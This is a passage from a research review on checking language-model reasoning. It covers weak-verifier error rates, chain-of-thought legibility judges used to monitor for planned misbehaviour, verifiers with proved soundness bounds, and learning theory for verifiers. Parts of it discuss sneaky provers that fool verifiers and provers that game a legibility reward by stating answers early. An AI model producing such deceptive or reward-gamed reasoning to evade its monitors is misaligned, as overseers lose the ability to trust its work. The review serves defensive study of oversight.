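In mathematics, Phi accepted fewer wrong traces from the provers with high transfer. The difference was much larger for natural errors, but these errors are harder to interpret because stronger provers tend to make less obvious mistakes. The token limit may also matter, because a long trace that stops before reaching an answer counts as wrong, and a verifier can reject it without following the reasoning.

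On the LSAT, higher transfer went with fewer false alarms but didn't help Phi find the injected errors. Transfer had a correlation of 0.82 with precision and −0.32 with recall, and the latter is not distinguishable from zero. Phi accepted 58% to 76% of the wrong traces, depending on the prover. Small differences between these rates mean little, because the samples can be small. For Kimi-K2, the published rates are consistent with Phi accepting 23 of only 31 wrong traces.

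The relationship reversed for natural errors on GPQA, where Phi accepted every wrong trace from Kimi-K2 and nearly every one from DeepSeek-R1. The negative correlation was no longer statistically significant after control for length, and neither was any other correlation on GPQA. Phi's balanced accuracy on these questions was only 54% to 57%, close to guessing. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking a scientific argument requires facts that the trace can't supply. A weak model can use a stated fact to finish a problem without being able to tell whether that fact is true, so transfer can be high even when the model can't check the trace.

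The results also depend on the verifier. On MATH with injected errors, OLMo's recall rose with transfer even more clearly than Phi's did. Llama's recall fell as transfer rose, with a correlation of −0.75, and so did its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Roytburg and colleagues write that the MATH result for F1 holds for all three verifiers, but their table shows the opposite for Llama. Llama's balanced accuracy on this test was 40%, worse than guessing, so its reversal is weak evidence about the traces, but it does suggest that legible reasoning helps with checking only when the verifier has some ability to check.

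All these correlations come from at most 11 models. Three verifiers, three datasets, two kinds of error and three measures give 54 correlations before any control for length, and two or three would probably reach the 5% significance level by chance. The MATH results for Phi are too strong to be explained by chance alone, but they cover only one verifier and one kind of problem.

### Asking a judge model whether a trace is readable

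A cheaper way to measure legibility is to ask a strong language model for a score. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, developed a prompt for this at Google DeepMind. Their aim was to check that people can still read a model's private reasoning and notice if it plans to misbehave. The judge gives two scores from 0 to 4:

- *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the original question.
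- *Coverage* is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer without further non-trivial reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues tested the judge on damaged traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply lowered legibility scores, and deleting important steps lowered coverage scores. They then scored five models' correct answers to hard problems. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

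Two of those models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, also appear in the transfer study. The judge gave them 99.7% and 99.2% for legibility, although their transfer differs by 14 points. The two studies used different problems, but the legibility scores are so close to the maximum that they leave little room for such a difference. On coverage, which is closer in meaning to transfer, GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1, at 96.7% against 98.1%.

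A strong judge may not detect a missing step if it can supply the step itself. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the steps a trace can omit and still receive full marks depend on the judge's abilities. A model with 3.8 billion parameters can't supply the same missing steps, so it may fail to finish a solution that the judge rated complete.

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is less reassuring, as its title indicates. An average close to 100% doesn't rule out occasional illegible traces. Emmons and colleagues also exclude wrong answers, partly because hard problems can confuse a model and make its reasoning less coherent. Their scores therefore describe the traces most likely to be legible.

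Even a perfect legibility score does not show whether the reasoning is right, because the judge's prompt excludes correctness from the assessment. One example in the prompt asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. In the trace, the model correctly derives 5, then calls this wrong, applies a nonexistent "Newton's law of triangles" and calculates 2.92. Its final answer is still 5, and the trace gets 4 out of 4 on both scores. These scores are reasonable for a monitor that looks for bad intentions, since a person can see everything the model did. If the final answer had been 6, the trace would not have been scored.

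*CLORE* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning, separates the two properties in the same way. It uses three judge models to estimate how much of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, and instructs them to ignore whether the answer is correct.

Missing steps are especially hard to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared prompts for a judge model that looks for errors in reasoning. Telling the judge to check specifically for missing premises raised its detection of them by 11 points, but also raised the share of sound traces it flagged from 20% to 50%. The judge also became worse at finding both contradictions and invented facts.

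### Legibility without an adversary

Transfer is defined only for a weak model continuing from correct reasoning, so a prover could have 100% transfer on its correct solutions and still write wrong ones that every verifier accepts. A prover scores well by being easy to follow, and a reader who follows its reasoning easily may also accept its mistakes.

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, measured both effects. Four models wrote reasoning for questions in arithmetic, science and common sense, and seven others answered the same questions after reading it. The readers reached the writer's conclusion, right or wrong, on 80% to 97% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The researchers then told each writer to put a subtle but fatal error into its own correct reasoning. After reading the altered versions, readers got wrong 28% to 49% of the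 questions they had answered correctly on their own. This happened most often on the two arithmetic datasets, where readers also followed the original reasoning most reliably.

The prompt told the readers to use the reasoning, not to judge it, so these are not false positive rates. Annotators who checked a sample of the altered traces also found a quarter of them incoherent. The comparison is still a useful correction to measurements of transfer that use only correct traces. A larger reader wasn't reliably safer. On all four datasets, Llama-3.1-70B abandoned more right answers than Phi-4, which has a fifth as many parameters.

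Roytburg and colleagues also found that weak models recovered the right answer much less often when a prover's trace led to a wrong one, with transfer about 33 points lower on average. Provers with high transfer on correct traces still tended to rank high on wrong ones, which is evidence against the idea that weak models merely copy whatever these provers conclude. But the wrong traces were not written to deceive, so they can't stand in for traces from a sneaky prover trained against a verifier.

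An adversary would matter more if developers used transfer as a reward, which Roytburg and colleagues suggest as future work. The easiest way for a prover to raise its score would be to state the answer in the first sentence, and early answers already raise Kimi-K2's score without such training. A prover that learned to do this would score well while giving a checker nothing to check. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their scores for the same reason, and say that the scores complement adversarial tests but can't replace them.

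Roytburg and colleagues don't claim that raising transfer would make traces easier to check, because they have only correlations, and a third property of the traces could affect both. They also left out most leading commercial models, because the developers don't publish the full reasoning. Summaries are available for some of these models, but a summary could be more or less legible than the original reasoning.

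They also did not test people. A trace that helps a small model may be tedious for a person to read, and reasoning that people find easy to read can persuade them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which had 25 participants per condition, people who saw a model's reasoning trace judged 64.5% of its answers to be correct, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. The 41.9% is one minus the precision of acceptance, not a false positive rate.

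In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants rate how easy the reasoning was to understand and separately pick the step that contains the error, if there is one. Comparing the two responses would show whether people find more errors in reasoning they consider clear, or only trust it more.

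## Error rates that come with a guarantee

The error rates and transfer scores in these experiments come from samples and could change with a different prover, reader or set of problems. In some settings, researchers can instead prove a limit on the error rate. The strongest proofs cover every prover, however capable. Others depend on assumptions about the attacker or the data. Some limit the number of mistakes a verifier makes while it learns.

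### Verifiers with proved error rates

Shu and colleagues built Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which a language-model agent must convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier is an ordinary program that follows a fixed protocol. In 36 tasks the agent submits a single piece of evidence, and in 24 it works with formal tools such as Lean. The other 40 require an exchange of messages and cover six kinds of problem.

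For each of the six, Shu and colleagues prove a limit on the soundness error that holds for every possible prover. They also prove a limit on the completeness error, which is the chance that the verifier rejects a properly conducted proof of a true claim.

| Problem | What the prover has to show | Completeness error | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph non-isomorphism | Two graphs differ in structure | 0 | $2^{-24}$ |
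| Sum-Check | A sum over a vast number of cases has a certain value | 0 | Below $2^{-50}$ |
| Circuit evaluation | A large arithmetic circuit gives a certain output | 0 | Below $2^{-49}$ |
| Circuit image size | A circuit has many different possible outputs | Below $10^{-10}$ | Just below $2^{-23}$ |
| Quantified formulas | A formula with nested "for all" and "there exists" is true | 0 | Below $2^{-49}$ |
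| Hamiltonicity | A graph has a route that visits every point once | 0 | $2^{-24}$ |

The largest of these soundness errors, just below $2^{-23}$, is about one in 8.4 million.

### Checking a sum without computing it

In Sum-Check, the prover adds up the values of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The benchmark's formulas each have at least $2^{288}$ values to add, too many for the verifier to add one by one.

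A formula with two variables is enough to show the method. Take $g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 4xy$, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at the four settings are 1, 1, 3 and 7, so the true sum is 12. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It adds up the two values of $y$, leaves $x$ open, and sends the result, $2 + 8x$.
2. The verifier puts in $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, gets 2 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 12. It then picks a random number for $x$, say 30. The prover's formula gives 242, which is 40 modulo 101, so the prover now has to show that $g(30,0) + g(30,1) = 40$.
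3. The prover sends $g$ with $x$ fixed at 30, which is $61 + 19y$. The verifier confirms that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 40, and picks a random $y$, say 7. The formula gives 93.
4. The verifier works out $g(30,7)$ for itself, gets 93 and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. It can't send the true formula $2 + 8x$, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 12. It might send $2 + 9x$, which passes the check. But two different straight lines share at most one point, so the random $x$ has at most one chance in 101 of being that point. At $x = 30$ the false line gives 70 instead of 40, and the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The verifier's final calculation reveals that the claim is false unless the prover was lucky in one of the two rounds, which has a probability of at most 2/101.

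In the benchmark, the arithmetic is modulo $2^{61}-1$, there are at most 400 rounds, and the prover sends curves that can cross at up to five points. The soundness error is therefore at most

$$\frac{5 \times 400}{2^{61}-1} < 2^{-50}.$$

The verifier must draw each random number after the prover has sent its formula, because a prover that knew the number would be 30 could choose a false line that gives the right value at 30. Nothing else in the argument depends on the prover, so the bound will also hold for future models.

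### How well models proved true claims

Each agent had ten minutes and one attempt per task. These are the numbers of tasks that six of the agents passed:

| Agent | Single piece of evidence (36) | Exchange of messages (40) | Formal tools (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 |
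| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 |

All the claims in the benchmark are true, so the scores measure how often agents can prove true claims. They do not test soundness, which rests on the proofs alone.

Unlike the soundness bounds, the scores depend heavily on the set-up. On the message-exchange tasks, Terra passed 9 of 40 with the standard instructions, 14 with practical advice about managing the exchange, and 22 when the instructions explained how each problem had been constructed. Sol's score of 24 was above its average of 21 over three runs. Shu and colleagues also chose the tasks partly by testing models on them, keeping a task only if Sol could complete it when given the reference solution and at least one weaker model failed without it.

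Because the completeness error is zero or negligible, a rejection almost certainly means that the agent failed to carry out the proof, whereas a solution rejected by a language model may well be correct. Shu and colleagues could therefore look for the causes of rejections in the agents' behaviour. They found practical faults, such as a badly formed message or a lost record of the exchange, in 7 of Sol's 16 failures and 18 of Terra's 31.

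A tiny soundness error also makes acceptance informative when true claims are rare. If an agent gets half of its true claims accepted, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at least $0.5 \times 2^{23}$, or about 4.2 million, compared with 4.5 for the invented verifier used earlier to explain precision. Even if only one claim in a million were true, an accepted claim would have about an 81% chance of being true.

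Shu and colleagues also describe a way to score agents on questions that nobody has answered. The agent tries to prove a claim in one session and its opposite in another, and gets credit only if exactly one attempt succeeds. The verifier needs no answer key, because a false claim has almost no chance of passing. They suggest using this method on open problems in mathematics, but the published scores don't use it.

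The proofs cover the protocols but not the programs that implement them. An AI agent wrote the verifiers and tested them on valid and invalid submissions. Human reviewers focused on whether the testing was adequate and the tasks made sense, rather than on the details of the code. A programming error or a leak of the verifier's random choices could let a false claim through far more often than the bound allows. The instructions forbid agents from looking outside their own workspace, and a separate audit checks each accepted exchange, but the evidence that these precautions work is empirical.

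### Why repetition works for a protocol

In the graph protocol, a prover with a false claim can only guess, so its chance of passing halves with each independent round and is $2^{-23}$ after 23 rounds. This reduction is called *amplification*. Merlin-Bench sends 24 shuffled graphs at once, which gives $2^{-24}$. Seeing them together doesn't help a prover with a false claim, because the shuffled graphs contain no information about which graph the verifier picked.

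Re-running a language-model verifier may achieve nothing of the kind, because some errors may pass every check. In the protocol, each false claim has at most an even chance of passing a round, while a measured false positive rate of 50% is only an average over the test set. Here are three verifiers that accept about half of wrong solutions in a single check:

| How the verifier behaves | Wrong solutions that pass 23 checks | The same, if the prover knows the verifier's blind spot |
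|---|---|---|
| Accepts every wrong solution half the time | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| Always accepts half of them and never accepts the rest | 50% | 100% |
| Always accepts one in 1,000 and accepts the rest half the time | 0.1% | 100% |

Repetition helps the third verifier a great deal on an ordinary sample of wrong solutions, but not at all against a prover that has found the one error in a thousand that always passes.

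Language models usually produce somewhat different text on each run, but this isn't enough for amplification. The variation may change the verdict on a doubtful solution, but it doesn't help with an error that the model misses every time. The graph protocol avoids this problem because its random shuffling removes everything a dishonest prover could use to do better than guessing. A developer could try something similar by having another model reword the solution before each check. That might catch errors that pass because of their phrasing, but rewording won't add a case that the proof leaves out.

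Repetition can also reduce completeness. If a verifier accepts a correct solution with probability 90% in each independent check, it accepts the solution in all 23 checks only 9% of the time. Five of the six protocols avoid this loss because they never reject a properly conducted proof of a true claim. The sixth, for circuit image size, runs 128 checks and requires only 64 to succeed. A similar majority vote among repeated runs of a language model reduces errors only on solutions that the model classifies correctly more than half the time. If a single run accepts a wrong solution 60% of the time, a majority vote is even more likely to accept it.

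### Bounds that depend on the attacker and the data

Wäldchen and colleagues introduced the *Merlin-Arthur classifier*, which gives a weaker guarantee for trained neural networks. A classifier called Arthur labels an input after seeing only a few of its features. A helpful prover, Merlin, selects features to lead Arthur to the right label, and a hostile one, Morgana, selects features to lead it to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which prover selected the features, and it can decline to answer.

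The original version selected pixels, which made it hard to train on large images and hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to turn each image into a list of concept scores. Merlin and Morgana then each select a fixed number of concepts. The paper measures completeness as the share of images that Arthur labels correctly from Merlin's selection, and soundness as the share that he either labels correctly or declines to label from Morgana's.

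Arthur needs to train against Morgana because he and Merlin could otherwise develop a private code. Suppose every picture of a boat or a car contains both sky and grass. Merlin could show sky for boats and grass for cars, and Arthur would label every picture correctly, although sky is no evidence of a boat. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a car.

The guarantee concerns how much Merlin's selection reveals about the label. For a class $k$, such as boats, it is

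$$I_k \;\ge\; H(Y_k) - H_b(P_k).$$

- $I_k$ is the average information, in bits, that the presence of the selected features gives about whether an input belongs to class $k$.
- $H(Y_k)$ is the uncertainty about this before anyone looks at the features. It is 1 bit if half of the inputs belong to the class, and 0.47 bits if a tenth do.
- $P_k$ is the *precision* of Merlin's selections. Take the features he selects from one input, find all the inputs that share them, and calculate the share that are on the same side of the line between $k$ and not-$k$. $P_k$ is the average of this share.
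- $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$.

If half the inputs are boats and precision is 90%, the selected features give at least 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1. If only a tenth are boats, the same precision doesn't guarantee any information, because always answering "not a boat" would be right 90% of the time.

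An invented example shows how precision follows from the measured errors. There are equal numbers of boats and cars. A hull is visible in 95% of the boat pictures and 5% of the car pictures, and a wheel in 95% of the car pictures and 5% of the boat pictures. Merlin shows a hull for a boat and a wheel for a car, and Arthur labels accordingly. Merlin fails on 5% of the pictures, and Morgana succeeds on 5%. Among pictures with a hull, 95% are boats. Counting Merlin's failures as zero, average precision is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

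| Merlin's failures and Morgana's successes, each | Precision, at least | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.30 bits |
| 5% | 90% | 0.54 bits |
| 1% | 98% | 0.86 bits |

This calculation assumes that Morgana finds every misleading hull and that Merlin always uses the same feature for a class. The general result replaces these assumptions with three quantities.

The *relative success rate*, $\alpha$, compares Morgana's ability to find useful features with Merlin's. If she found the hull in only a fifth of the car pictures that contain one, her measured success rate would be 1% instead of 5%. Hulls would then appear to have 99% precision, although their true precision would still be 95%.

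The *asymmetric feature correlation*, $\kappa$, accounts for misleading features that are concentrated in a few inputs. Suppose 100 boat pictures each have a different number on the sail, and Merlin shows Arthur the number. Of 100 car pictures, one shows a van with a poster listing all the numbers, and the other 99 contain none of them. Arthur answers "boat" whenever he sees a number. Merlin never fails on a boat, and Morgana succeeds on only 1% of the cars. Yet each number appears in exactly one boat picture and one car picture, so it is no evidence of a boat. A large $\kappa$ allows for this and weakens the bound.

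The last quantity, the *class imbalance*, is easy to estimate by counting labels, but Turan and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ cannot in general be estimated from data. A low measured success rate for Morgana may therefore mean that Merlin's features are informative, that Morgana is a poor attacker, or that the misleading features are bunched together.

Measuring precision directly would avoid these assumptions, but it requires the same selected features to appear in many inputs. That works for short lists of concepts that are either present or absent, but not for dense numerical descriptions, because two images rarely have exactly the same scores. For these reasons, Turan and colleagues use the theory to justify measuring completeness and soundness, but do not calculate the guarantee itself in their experiments.

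### What it costs never to accept an error

A prover that trains against a verifier, or responds to its verdicts, may keep producing new kinds of solution. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes no assumption about where solutions come from. The verifier sees a series of solutions in any order, even one an adversary has chosen. For each solution, it names the first wrong step or accepts the whole solution, and an expert then gives the correct verdict. Accepting a wrong step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake.

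The learner starts with a set $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. If it is allowed both to accept errors and to reject correct steps, it can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 |H|$ mistakes. If it must never accept an error, it can accept a step only when all the remaining candidates accept it. Rejecting a correct step may then eliminate just one candidate, so the learner can make up to $|H| - 1$ mistakes.

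Suppose solutions use eight rules, exactly one of which is invalid, and the learner doesn't know which. There are eight candidate verifiers, each rejecting a different rule. A learner that must never accept an error has to reject each rule until the expert has confirmed it, so it can make seven wrongful rejections. A learner that is allowed to accept one error can start by accepting every rule. The first time the invalid rule appears, the expert points it out, and the learner makes no more mistakes. With 1,000 rules, the strict learner can make 999 mistakes, while the other still makes only one.

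Whether strictness is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With eight rules, the strict learner does less harm in the worst case only if one false acceptance is more than seven times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

For some sets of candidate verifiers, strictness doesn't raise the limit on mistakes. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a river-crossing puzzle in which the verifier has to learn which moves are legal. If there are ten possible moves, there are $2^{10}$ possible sets of legal moves, each with its own candidate verifier. A strict learner accepts only moves that the expert has confirmed. Each wrongful rejection teaches it one more legal move, so it makes at most ten mistakes, which is also the limit for the majority method.

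In other cases, allowing a single false acceptance makes most of the difference. Suppose there are 30 common rules, of which ten are invalid, and 1,000 rare ones, of which one is invalid. The formula that Balcan and colleagues derive for this kind of class gives these worst cases:

| False acceptances allowed | Mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 |
| 1 to 10 | 21 |
| 11 or more | 11 |

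Strictness about the common rules costs about ten extra mistakes, while strictness about the rare ones costs almost a thousand.

A verifier that rarely accepts an error can make a weak prover much more reliable. If a prover gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution correctly about once in a million attempts. Balcan and colleagues have the verifier check each step as the prover writes it, and let the prover retry any rejected step. If the prover always has a reasonable chance of finding a correct next step, the pair can solve most problems. When the prover runs out of attempts, the system answers "I don't know", so if the verifier never accepts an error, the system never gives a wrong solution.

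A verifier's error rates depend on how it is trained. Balcan and colleagues describe a prover that behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, after which it often proposes one particular invalid step, so a wrongful rejection can lead to a false acceptance later. A perfect verifier would never trigger this behaviour, so recordings of one at work contain no examples of it. They prove that a verifier trained only on such recordings must either reject many correct steps or accept errors much more often than one that an expert corrects during its own exchanges with the prover.

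All these mistake limits assume that $H$ contains a perfect verifier. If every candidate overlooks the same error, even the strict learner will accept it, because the candidates are unanimous.

### Which assumptions fail for ordinary prose

A language model that checks free-form reasoning lacks most of what these guarantees require:

- **An exact definition of a false claim.** Each protocol starts from a precise mathematical statement. In ordinary prose, people have to decide what an argument claims and how much detail it needs, and experts sometimes disagree.
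- **A known chance of catching every false claim.** Nobody has proved such a limit for a language model, and testing gives only an average.
- **Random choices that matter and that the prover can't predict.** A language model's weights stay the same from one check to the next, so a prover that trains against it can learn which errors it misses.
- **Almost no wrongful rejections.** Language models reject some correct solutions, so requiring more checks to pass will usually reject more of them.
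- **A hostile prover of known strength.** When an attack on a language-model verifier fails, nobody knows what a better attacker would have found.
- **Features that recur.** Two written solutions seldom contain the same passage, so researchers can't count how often a passage goes with a correct answer. Nor can they tell whether misleading passages are concentrated in a few solutions.
- **A perfect verifier among the candidates.** A small model may be unable to check a specialist subject however it is trained, because it can't hold the necessary knowledge.
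- **An expert who always gives the right correction.** Experts overlook some errors, and a learner that treats a mistaken correction as true may eliminate the perfect verifier.
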